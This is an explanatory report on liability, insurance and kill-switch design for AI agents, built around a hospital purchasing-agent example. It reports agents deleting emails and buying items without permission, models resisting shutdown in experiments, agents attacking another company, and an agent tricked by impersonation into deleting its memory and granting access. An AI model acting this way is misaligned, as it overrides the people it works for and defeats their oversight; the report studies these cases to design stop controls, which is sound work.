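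Users can give up control too. Interface warns that people might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents if they expect to be "off the hook", so it would keep them responsible for choosing the agent and deciding to use it. Yao would allow a user's share of liability to increase if they switched off confirmation requests, provided the product had clearly explained the risk. But a general permission to act autonomously wouldn't excuse a developer whose agent published false accusations about someone.

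The reply works less well when there are good reasons for giving up control. A developer that releases an open-weight model can no longer withdraw it, but many researchers and small companies benefit from the release. The efficiency test can count the loss of those benefits as a drawback of keeping control, though people will disagree about how large they are. It's also harder to prove what a company could have built than what it did build. A claimant can point to competitors' products or the company's own earlier versions. Railway's website is an ideal example because it already had the delay that the API lacked.

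The trade groups supporting Tesla say the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety feature by demanding several more, and that manufacturers will respond by adding none. This objection would be strong if liability depended on the features a product already had, but if it depends on what the manufacturer could reasonably have provided, leaving out every safety feature would increase the manufacturer's liability.

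### When a party can't pay

A share of liability is worth only as much as the liable party can pay. In 1986, Shavell analysed the judgment-proof problem, in which people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose the agent maker has only $100,000, and its safeguard costs $15,000. If the maker could pay its full $250,000 share, omitting the safeguard would add $25,000 in expected liability, so it would install the safeguard. But because the maker can't lose more than $100,000, its expected liability is at most $10,000, and it saves at least $5,000 by leaving the safeguard out.

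After an accident, someone must also bear the $150,000 shortfall. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the victim bears it. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole amount from any liable party, and the liable parties must then divide the cost among themselves. If the deployer and the cloud provider cover the shortfall in proportion to their own shares, they pay the following amounts.

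| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays | $420,000 | $505,000 |
| Cloud provider pays | $330,000 | $395,000 |
| Agent maker pays | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Victim bears | $150,000 | $0 |

Joint and several liability is better for the victim than several liability. It also gives a hospital a reason to check that its agent builder has enough money or insurance before buying the product. But it leads careful claimants to sue the richest defendant, so a large cloud provider could pay nearly all the damages for a failure that was mostly someone else's. Kornhauser and Revesz found in 1990 that neither rule always gives better incentives when some parties may be insolvent.

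For high-stakes agents, the victim's position should probably decide who covers the share of a liable party that cannot pay. A patient cannot choose a hospital's suppliers or check their accounts, but the hospital can. The EU's Product Liability Directive already makes companies jointly and severally liable when two or more are liable for the same damage. When the claimant was partly at fault, as PocketOS may have been, a possible compromise is to divide the unpaid share among all the parties at fault, including the claimant, as the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model law for American states, would do.

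### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance deals with part of the judgment-proof problem because the insurer can pay when the deployer can't. It can also restore incentives that divided liability weakens. Suppose the law requires the deployer to insure against the whole $1 million loss. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $100,000 without the deployer's safeguard and $40,000 with it. The deployer would save $60,000 in premiums by spending $40,000 on the safeguard. If it had to insure only its 42% share, the safeguard would save it only about $25,000 in premiums, so it would leave the safeguard out.

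Insurance premiums can reward a safeguard only if the insurer can tell whether it exists. If an insurer charged every customer the same price, a deployer would gain nothing by being careful. Yao suggests that insurers could use interaction logs and built-in safeguards to set premiums, and cites a liability policy for small businesses' AI risks that a subsidiary of the reinsurer Munich Re introduced in March 2026. Insurers would also have little experience with these risks, and a single faulty update could cause claims from hundreds of customers at once. Private policies may not be large enough to cover catastrophic harms.

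Another possibility is for the principal to deposit money before putting the agent to work, which a court could use to compensate victims. Leibo and colleagues propose something similar for agents without an owner, whose operating capital a court could seize. The money would be easy to find, and victims could get it quickly. But a $50,000 deposit would cover only 5% of a $1 million loss, and an agent could spend its operating capital before anyone made a claim. A separate account that the agent can't use would be safer. The deposit should guarantee victims a minimum without limiting what the principal owes.

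Haykel discusses no-fault compensation schemes, which pay victims without deciding who was to blame. They suit harms too small to justify a lawsuit. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, even though OpenAI had designed it to ask before making purchases. They also suit cases where nobody can work out how the harm happened. But a fund that charges every deployer the same fee takes away the reason to be careful, unless it can later recover its payments from the companies at fault.

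Haykel also considers giving companies immunity from liability in exchange for audits and greater openness. The audits would then have to check the specific safeguards that liability would otherwise encourage. A general review of Railway's security might well have missed the difference between deleting a volume through its website and through a program.

A shared fund is most useful when nobody can identify the agent's principal. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers pay for, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar body for AI agents could charge deployers according to the risks their agents create, and pay victims while investigators look for the principal. If the principal is identified later, as OpenAI was after the Hugging Face intrusion, the fund could claim the money back.

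## What it takes to stop a running agent

Liability and insurance pay for harm after it happens. Stopping an agent can limit harm while it is happening, but this often takes more than one switch.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent's software had to condense its record of the conversation, and Yue says her instruction to wait was lost. The agent started deleting emails and kept going despite three messages telling it to stop. Screenshots that Willison describes show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03.

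Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. In a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

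Yue's messages were probably just more text for the model to process. Killing the processes worked because it stopped the program that carried out the model's requests. She could do this because she had the computer within reach. A hospital's purchasing agent might run on a cloud supplier's servers, use another company's model and order through a wholesaler's website, so the hospital couldn't stop all of it from one place.

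### The six stop sites

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent. The table applies them to the hospital.

| Stop site | What a halt achieves | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no more instructions | Tool calls it has already made, such as an order on its way to the wholesaler | Model provider |
| Tool connections | The agent loses a tool, such as the payment service | The program can retry, or use another tool | Deployer |
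| The program's server | The agent program stops | The model still serves other programs, and the agent program can start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud supplier |
| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The agent program, along with any tool calls already under way | Model provider |
| The processors | The model can't run on them | Models on other processors | Chip maker or regulator |
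| The power supply | The equipment shuts down | Anything running elsewhere | Utility or data centre |

Without help from others, the hospital can usually act only at the tool connections, and at the program's server if it runs the program itself. The tool connections are the most useful place to stop a purchasing agent, because its orders and payments have to pass through them. But the hospital has to close all the relevant ones, because an agent that loses access to the ordering platform might email the supplier instead.

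Shutting down the model's servers, the processors or the power would also cut off other customers, so nobody is likely to do it for one faulty purchasing agent. Control over processors is mostly theoretical. Perez notes that export controls restrict who can acquire processors, but not what the processors do once they are running. Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

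Perez doesn't present the six sites as a complete list. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that store would have been another way to disrupt them.

### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

In experiments, some models have acted to prevent their own shutdown, even when instructed to allow it. The hospital can reasonably start by asking the agent to stop, but it also needs a control that works without the agent's cooperation and that the agent can't change or switch off. As Perez notes, conventional means such as revoking credentials or closing accounts will work, because a model can act only through the agent program.

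An agent can also keep acting after a stop command without resisting it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all six, at least one type of tool call could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Whether this happened depended on technical details of how the tool ran, which someone pressing "cancel" would have no reason to know.

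Five of the frameworks can pause to ask for approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause. If a purchasing agent asked a pharmacist to approve a heparin order and paid the supplier in the same step, the payment could go through before the pharmacist rejected the order. When Khan ran real models on unmodified frameworks, actions went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw did not show up.

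Khan's solution is a separate gate that every action must pass before it takes effect. The gate blocked all the failures found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. It can't block an action that goes around it, so the hospital would have to make sure the agent can't reach its suppliers or bank any other way.

Some companies are moving the controls further away from the agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the chip maker NVIDIA launched a platform in September 2026 that can quarantine an agent from separate hardware if it tries to leave its isolated environment. The stop mechanism needs protection too. Perez recounts that investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 found malware built to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state.

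### What a halt leaves behind

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The messages and payments it sent have gone out, and the records it changed stay changed until somebody corrects them. A hospital can ask a supplier for a refund, but it can't take back a dose that a nurse gave because of a wrong record.

Limiting what an agent can make final is therefore worthwhile. If a company holds payments overnight, or keeps deleted data for 48 hours as Railway now does, even a late stop can prevent some of the harm. Perez also recommends keeping offline copies of essential records and testing whether staff can restore them.

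An agent can also set up actions that will happen later without it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists scheduled jobs, queued messages, reservations and webhooks (automatic messages that one system sends another when something happens). For example, the purchasing agent might reserve heparin at 2 p.m. and queue a message to confirm the order at 6 p.m. At 3 p.m., the hospital cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and ends its process. All three steps succeed, but at 6 p.m. another program reads the message and confirms the order.

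Each of the three steps did less than the hospital wanted. A system accepted the cancellation request, one token became invalid, and one process ended, but none of this affected the message in the queue.

Zhu and Wang propose that the hospital retire the authority behind the whole task, and that every service that could still act on that authority refuse to. They tried this in a small set of tests without real outside services. An action that was already scheduled still went through when they only cancelled the task or only retired the authority centrally. It failed when they also put a block in the service that would have carried it out.

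Sub-agents further complicate a shutdown because several agents may share one. If the pharmacy's and the radiology department's agents both use the same sub-agent to compare prices, shutting down everything below the pharmacy's agent also disrupts radiology. But shutting down only the hospital's own agents may leave a sub-agent running at another company. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing a single delegation and letting a sub-agent continue only if it still has valid authority from someone else.

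Copies of an agent may be hard to find. A halted agent can start again on another server, and *Law at the Speed of AI* cites October 2026 research by Anthropic for the claim that models may soon be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. Revoking a purchasing agent's credentials is more practical than searching for its copies, though it wouldn't stop a copy that breaks into systems without credentials.

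### Safe states and controlled stops

Even a halt that works everywhere can do harm. An agent switching heparin suppliers may have cancelled the old standing order but not yet placed the new one. If the hospital stops it then, no heparin is on the way, and the wards may run out before anyone notices.

A halted system is in a safe state if it causes no further harm, including harm from being halted. For the purchasing agent, this means no new orders can go out, a person has checked every pending order, and the wards can still get the medicines they need.

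Engineers have long dealt with this problem. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes between cutting the power immediately (stop category 0) and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power (category 1). Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process controlled. An escalator slows gradually in an ordinary stop so people don't fall, but its emergency button stops it at once.

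A hospital needs to be able to stop its agent either immediately or in a controlled way. If someone has hijacked the agent and is using it to steal money, the hospital should cut off all its access immediately and deal with any shortages afterwards. If the agent is only choosing expensive suppliers, a pharmacist can first complete any half-finished changes. People or ordinary software should manage the controlled stop, because a faulty model is unreliable at identifying which tasks are safe to finish.

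The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act doesn't define that state or explain how to reach it. The hospital would have to work out both for its own agent before anything goes wrong.

### A stop plan for the purchasing agent

Suppose a pharmacist discovers at 2 p.m. that the agent has twice ordered heparin at the wrong strength. The hospital could follow a plan like this:

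| Step | What the hospital does | How it confirms the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze new actions | Sets the gate between the agent and its tools to reject every new request | A harmless test request fails |
| 2. Revoke credentials | Cancels the agent's tokens and any that sub-agents obtained through it | The wholesaler and payment service both refuse the old tokens |
| 3. Cancel pending orders | Has a pharmacist keep the orders patients need and cancel the rest, along with queued payments and scheduled jobs | The wholesaler's and bank's own lists match the pharmacist's |
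| 4. Halt sub-agents | Pauses those on its own servers and asks other companies to stop theirs | Each company confirms that nothing is running or waiting |
| 5. Preserve logs | Copies the logs, the agent's memory and its settings to storage the agent can't reach | Someone opens the copy and finds the latest orders |
| 6. Switch to a manual fallback | Has pharmacists order by phone or through their own accounts | The wholesaler acknowledges the first manual order |
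| 7. Check the whole system | Compares the results with a list of every service the agent could use | No service on the list is still active or unaccounted for |

The hospital has to revoke the agent's credentials before cancelling its pending orders, because otherwise the agent could place them again. Pharmacists also need their own logins, because revoking credentials they shared with the agent could prevent them from cancelling its orders.

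In step 4, the hospital should pause its sub-agents rather than delete them, because their memory may contain evidence that would explain what went wrong. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating unsafe data and recording its source and destinations before deleting anything.

Urgent orders can't wait until step 6, so pharmacists should be able to place them by phone as soon as the freeze begins. Perez suggests that a fallback should provide a defined minimum service instead of trying to restore normal operations. For a pharmacy, this could be a printed list of medicines that must never run out, with the suppliers' phone numbers, and staff need to practise using it.

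In step 7, the hospital may not get a clear answer from every service. Zhu and Wang distinguish between work that has stopped, work that is still active and work whose status is unknown. If a price-comparison company doesn't reply, its sub-agent's status remains unknown however long the hospital waits. The hospital can still prevent the sub-agent from buying anything if the wholesaler and payment service confirm that they will refuse its requests.

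Some clean-up remains after the agent has stopped. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent with a revoked session may still be registered and trusted by other systems, so a hospital retiring the agent must remove its identity too. The wrong product code could also survive in the agent's memory, a stored plan or a file that other agents read. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that retired systems can keep influencing people's decisions. For instance, pharmacists might still be using minimum stock levels that the agent chose.

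### Authority that expires unless someone renews it

A stop plan works only if someone starts it and the order reaches every service involved. Neither is needed when the agent's authority expires unless something outside the agent keeps renewing it, as in the registry proposal. Many chemical plants are designed similarly, so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state.

Short-lived tokens are one way to do this. If each token lasts 15 minutes and the agent takes 600 actions an hour, it can take at most 150 more actions after the last renewal. With one-minute tokens, it can take at most 10. But with shorter tokens, brief network faults interrupt the agent more often. Expiry also shares some of the limits of revocation. Zhu and Wang point out that a service may check a token when it accepts a task but not when it completes the task.

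Requiring an agent to renew its token is a safeguard only if renewal can be refused. A timer that renews the token unconditionally every 15 minutes would keep a faulty agent running all night. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should trigger revocation, including the end of a task, a change of model, a leaked credential and an unusual pattern of tool calls. The hospital's software could check for these before each renewal, and a pharmacist could renew the agent's overall authority once per shift.

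The hospital also needs to notice when an agent goes silent. The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) has agents signal regularly that they are running, and a server marks an agent as unreachable if no signal arrives for 2.5 times the agreed interval, or two and a half minutes for an agent that signals once a minute. An unreachable agent may still be placing orders, so the hospital should stop renewing its authority. But a regular signal doesn't prove that an agent is working properly, because a hijacked agent can keep sending it.

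Perez describes proposals for processors that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically authorised them. Withholding authorisation would then be a practical way to stop an agent running on those processors. Doing so by mistake could also halt many unrelated systems, so a lot would depend on who made the decision and on what evidence.

### What deployed products offer

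*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. It found no documented way to stop four others that could act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Five of the 30 gave users little opportunity to intervene during a run.

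Some business products only let customers stop all their agents at once or withdraw the deployment. A hospital using such a product might have to stop the agent that books appointments to stop the one that buys drugs, which would give staff a reason to hesitate. Agents built with watsonx or n8n can also start automatically, for example when an email arrives, so ending one run wouldn't prevent the next.

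The researchers didn't test any of the products. Some of the four may have a stop control that the documentation doesn't mention, and some of the 20 documented controls may not work reliably, as Khan's tests of frameworks suggest. Staufer and colleagues presented the index at a conference in June 2026, but its information is almost a year old, and these products change quickly.

There is even less public information about undoing what an agent has done. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 public documents and other materials about agentic systems and found that only two clearly described recovery or rollback, while 38 did so in part. Companies may have controls they don't describe publicly, so these counts don't show how many systems can recover.

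A hospital therefore can't rely on the agent's documentation to know whether it can stop the agent. Before giving the agent access to the pharmacy account, the hospital should run the whole stop plan in a test environment, with an order waiting in a queue and a sub-agent running on another company's server. It should repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool, because each tool adds a connection that the hospital must close to stop the agent.

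## Who may stop an agent, on what evidence, and when it may restart

Even a well-tested stop plan needs someone with the authority to use it. Suppose a night pharmacist notices that the hospital's AI purchasing agent has ordered heparin at an unusual strength. She knows how to halt the agent, but it belongs to the procurement department, a halt would delay orders for every ward, and she isn't certain the order is wrong. If nobody has told her that she has the authority to halt it, she may well leave a note for the morning staff instead.

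Perez argues that a working stop needs more than a kill switch, and that the law must also settle what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Evidence is a sign of danger, such as smoke or a pressure reading. The question of whose knowledge counts is about whether anyone has to listen when a passenger, rather than a driver, reports the smoke.

The table gives Perez's answers for three older technologies in simplified form, and adds the hospital's agent.

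| | What can people stop? | Who may stop it? | What evidence is enough? | Whose knowledge counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A danger they can see | Everyone's |
| Process plant | The process, but only in a set order | Trained operators | Readings beyond a preset threshold | Certified experts' |
| Railway | One train, with effects on the trains around it | Drivers and controllers, often after a passenger's alarm | Signals that the rulebook defines for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
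| Purchasing agent | Its orders and payments, but not every part of the system | Whoever the hospital has named, if anyone | Whatever the hospital has written down, if anything | Mostly the suppliers', unless the hospital runs its own checks |

### Escalators, refineries and railways

Anyone may stop an escalator because the danger is easy to see and stopping is usually safe. Transit authorities have still disagreed about how visible the stop button should be. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its buttons, fearing that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

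After riders failed to press the stop button for a man trapped by an escalator in 2026, Boston's transit authority ran a publicity campaign. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. One rescue can't prove that the campaign worked, but telling people they may press a button takes little effort.

A refinery can't give everyone the power to shut it down, because an abrupt halt can be dangerous. US federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. A worker who notices a leak may refuse to do dangerous work, but that doesn't stop the plant. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

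The Californian arrangement would suit a hospital well. A nurse who receives the wrong heparin could recommend stopping the agent, and the pharmacist on duty could order it stopped without first consulting the finance department.

The person in charge must also recognise the danger. In 2014, the control room at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, received several alarms, but staff blamed them on a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

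A train passenger may see smoke in the carriage that the driver can't, but the driver knows whether the train is in a tunnel. On current British carriages, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform.

This division of authority makes sense, but passengers need to know that someone has heard them. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm, which worked, but they saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. Similarly, a nurse who recommends stopping the agent should quickly hear who is dealing with it.

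### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading is probably the closest precedent for a company's duty to stop its own software. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When customers' orders reactivated the function, the server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

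Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No software enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

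The engineers looked for the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers then began making the same error. Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for its engineers on when to disconnect it.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $51 million. The engineers' hesitation is understandable, because the system handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, but that large a share is also a good reason to decide in advance who may disconnect it.

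The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### What the trading rules require

The market access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear erroneous or duplicated. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand over certain compliance checks, by written contract, to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out. It can't hand over the financial limits, and it remains responsible for the whole system.

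According to the National Law Review, SEC staff allow brokers to use other companies' risk tools if the brokers keep exclusive control and don't simply trust the supplier's description. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, criticises firms that don't understand how their vendors' controls work or that let a trading platform set their financial limits.

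A hospital can have exclusive control over the gate between an agent and its tools, but not over the entire agent, because another company runs the model. The hospital would set the spending limits, and its control would be exclusive only if no one else could raise them, including the agent builder through a software update.

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues where they trade. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists the article as applicable since 3 January 2018, with no known changes.

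*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, explains that a firm can combine procedures and switches instead of having a single button for all its systems, as long as one decision by the firm can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. Under the same rule, a hospital pharmacist could cancel only the heparin orders, or all orders, without persuading each supplier separately.

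Cancelling unexecuted orders probably wouldn't have saved Knight, because its trades were going through while the server kept sending new orders. The firm needed to disconnect the server. The EU regulation separately requires that firms' development and testing methods allow them to switch off an algorithm when necessary.

The regulation also requires that compliance staff either have direct access to the kill function or be able to contact someone who does at all times. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge those responsible for the trading. Each year, the firm must test its systems and controls, including the kill function, under at least twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Such a test is much more informative than a signed certificate. Knight's chief executive had signed one under the US rule less than five months before the loss.

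Trading venues can also stop a firm. An EU rule reproduced by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, requires venues to be able to suspend a member's access on their own initiative or at the request of the member, the regulator or certain others. A drug wholesaler could offer to suspend a hospital's access in the same way.

New AI trading systems may not have such controls. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that none of the academic designs it reviewed described order limits or kill switches outside the language model. Licensed firms' systems may have them. ESMA's February 2026 briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading also touches on AI.

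### Checking that a stop order is genuine

Each additional person who can stop an agent is another person an impostor can impersonate. In a test described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posed as the owner of an AI agent called Ash on the chat platform Discord by changing their display name to the owner's. They did this in a channel where Ash had already refused their requests. Ash checked the account's user ID, which hadn't changed, and refused again.

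The researcher then contacted Ash in a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. It followed instructions to shut down, delete the files containing its memory and settings, and give the researcher administrative access.

In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to keep its rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. New "holidays" in the document then led Ash to try to shut down other agents.

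An attacker who could do this to a hospital's purchasing agent on a Friday evening might leave the wards short of medicine by Monday. The hospital should therefore send stop orders to the gate, not to the agent. Perez argues that the agent should have no say in whether an order is valid. The gate would check the sender's identity and whether that person may give that order. Giving Ash its owner's permanent user ID would have made the Discord attack harder, but *Agents of Chaos* points out that agents may work on platforms without a reliable ID.

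Identity checks take time, and a pharmacist who has forgotten her password at 1 a.m. may give up on stopping an agent. Anyone can stop an escalator by pressing a button, without logging in. Perez would require a similar manual control on physical equipment that an agent operates, so that even a child could stop an overheating oven.

A sensible compromise is to require stronger proof of identity for commands that are harder to undo. In a pharmacy, for example, any worker could press a wall button that freezes new orders for thirty minutes, since the locked door already keeps most strangers out. Cancelling pending orders would require a pharmacist's login. The authority to stop the agent shouldn't include deleting its memory or changing its administrator, so an impostor could cause a delay but couldn't take over the agent.

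### Stopping too late and stopping wrongly

A stop can be deadly if the people who order it don't know what depends on the machine. In July 2013, an oil train was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Perez recounts that firefighters responding to a fire in its lead locomotive shut the engine down, following the railway's instructions. But the engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the hand brakes couldn't hold the train alone. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

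Most wrong stops do less damage. Passengers on Greater Anglia, a British train operator, maliciously pulled the alarm 219 times in 2018, causing more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each time.

Whether to stop depends on how likely the problem is to be real, how much harm a stop would prevent, and how much the stop would cost. A stop is worthwhile if

probability that the problem is real × harm the stop would prevent > cost of stopping.

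The table uses invented figures for the hospital.

| Suspected problem | Possible stop | Cost of stopping | Harm prevented if the problem is real | Stop if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong heparin strength | Freeze all purchasing overnight | $2,000 | $1 million | 0.2% |
| Wrong heparin strength | Freeze heparin orders only | $200 | $1 million | 0.02% |
| Wrong blood type in an emergency order | Cancel the order, which may delay a transfusion | $200,000 | $1 million | 20% |
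| Overpriced gloves | Freeze all purchasing overnight | $2,000 | $500 | Never |

The pharmacist should therefore freeze the heparin orders even if she thinks they are probably fine. Stopping the emergency blood order requires much stronger evidence, or a quick call to the ward. If half the harm has already happened by the time she acts, a stop can prevent only the other half, so the probability needed to justify it doubles.

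Narrow stops need less evidence because they do less harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second order to the same effect. Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast. Nobody can know whether the halt prevented another disaster, so it is hard to judge whether the halt was a mistake.

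### Getting people to stop in time

The person deciding may face different consequences from the organisation. Suppose the pharmacist expects a reprimand if she stops the agent for no reason, and would pay $500 to avoid it. People may never trace a missed error to her, so she would pay only $5,000 to avoid missing one. She will stop the agent only if she thinks the probability of an error is above about 9%, 45 times the hospital's threshold of 0.2%.

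Protecting her from blame brings the two thresholds closer together. The hospital could promise not to discipline anyone for a stop made in good faith, even if it proves unnecessary. London's transport byelaws similarly penalise people for activating an emergency system only if they do so "without reasonable cause". When the agent makes a real error and nobody stops it, the hospital should also ask why, since otherwise doing nothing remains safer for the employee.

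Preset triggers help because people can choose them calmly, without pressure from an angry manager. The hospital's gate could freeze drug orders automatically if an order's strength wasn't on the approved list. But a trigger can leave gaps. Knight's cap on order prices didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, which included all 212 that caused the loss.

Experts disagree about how much of the decision to stop an agent should be left to people. Ghanem, writing about software security, thinks halting a system is one of the few jobs that should stay with people. Perez thinks the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself and then call a person. For a purchasing agent, automatic freezes seem right where the warning sign is clear and a delay would do little harm. A pharmacist should decide about emergency orders, and should always be able to stop the agent for reasons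 nobody foresaw.

Rehearsals let staff practise deciding whether to stop an agent, as well as the technical steps. The hospital could stage an alarm at night and measure how long the pharmacist takes to act, whether she can reach the suppliers, and whether the wards still get their medicines. Some rehearsals should use an alarm that doesn't justify a full stop, because otherwise staff will learn always to press the button. A rehearsal would show very little if everyone knew the time and the right response in advance.

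### What the written authority should contain

The hospital should put these decisions in a short document that the pharmacist can find at night. It might say the following.

| Part | The hospital's rule |
|---|---|
| Holders and deputies | The pharmacist on duty may stop the agent without asking anyone. The chief pharmacist and a named deputy take turns on call. Any employee may recommend a stop and must get an answer within ten minutes. |
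| Triggers | The gate freezes drug orders if a strength isn't on the approved list, if it receives a duplicate order or if daily spending passes $20,000. A pharmacist may also act on reasonable suspicion. |
| Rights against suppliers | The builder, model provider and wholesaler answer calls at night, act on a verified request within fifteen minutes and confirm what is still running. |
| Fallback | Pharmacists order essential medicines by phone. The finance department pays urgent invoices by hand. |
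| Preserved evidence | The hospital and its suppliers keep all logs, messages and agent memory until an investigator releases them. |
| Restart | The medical director decides, after seeing test results. Nobody whose pay depends on the agent's savings may take part in the decision. |

The document should name the people who may stop each agent the hospital uses, and deputies for when they are asleep or on holiday. Some practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed feared agents that kept giving themselves tasks with no clear owner to stop them. Nearly all the practitioners wanted an inventory listing each agent, its owner and where it runs.

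The supplier contracts are probably the hardest part. Without them, the hospital depends on goodwill, as did the companies that tried to contain the Conficker computer worm from 2008. Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A hospital needs its suppliers to agree before an emergency, and to promise not to charge it for a stop requested in good faith.

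In Above the Law, the lawyer Olga Mack argues that contracts for AI agents should match each party's responsibility to its control over the agent and its ability to see what the agent does. Mack warns that a customer promised "logs upon request" may still be unable to reconstruct what happened. The contract should therefore specify what the logs record, such as what triggered each action and whether a person approved it. A small pharmacy may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, so agent builders should offer them as standard.

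The broker's exclusive control under the US trading rule can be combined with Perez's proposal that everyone who controls part of an AI system should have to maintain a way to stop it. A hospital can be the only party able to loosen its agent's limits, while the provider and the wholesaler can also halt the agent. They may need to do so when the hospital can't, for example because an attacker has locked its staff out.

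### When the agent may restart

Restarting an agent should require more proof than stopping it, because there is more time to decide and a mistake could repeat the original harm. The regulatory response to the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX is a useful model. Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the grounding lasted about twenty months. Before the planes could fly again, Boeing had to make the flight-control software compare two sensors instead of relying on one, limit how often it could activate, and leave the pilots in control. The US regulator also required new training.

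According to Perez, the US grounding order set no return date and didn't make the return depend on finishing the accident investigation. The same was true of the regulator's 2013 grounding of Boeing's 787 over battery fires. In both cases, operators had to complete an approved fix before flying again. This approach suits AI agents because investigators may never learn exactly why a model produced a wrong product code. The hospital could still restart the agent if it had shown that the gate now blocks every unapproved strength.

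Before restarting, the hospital should repeat the failed order in a test environment, check that nothing from the previous run is still pending, and issue new credentials. It could then let the agent order only gloves for a week and add medicines gradually. The SEC's account of Knight shows the risk of fixing only the immediate fault. In 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly used test data. It corrected that problem but didn't look more broadly at how its systems could send erroneous orders.

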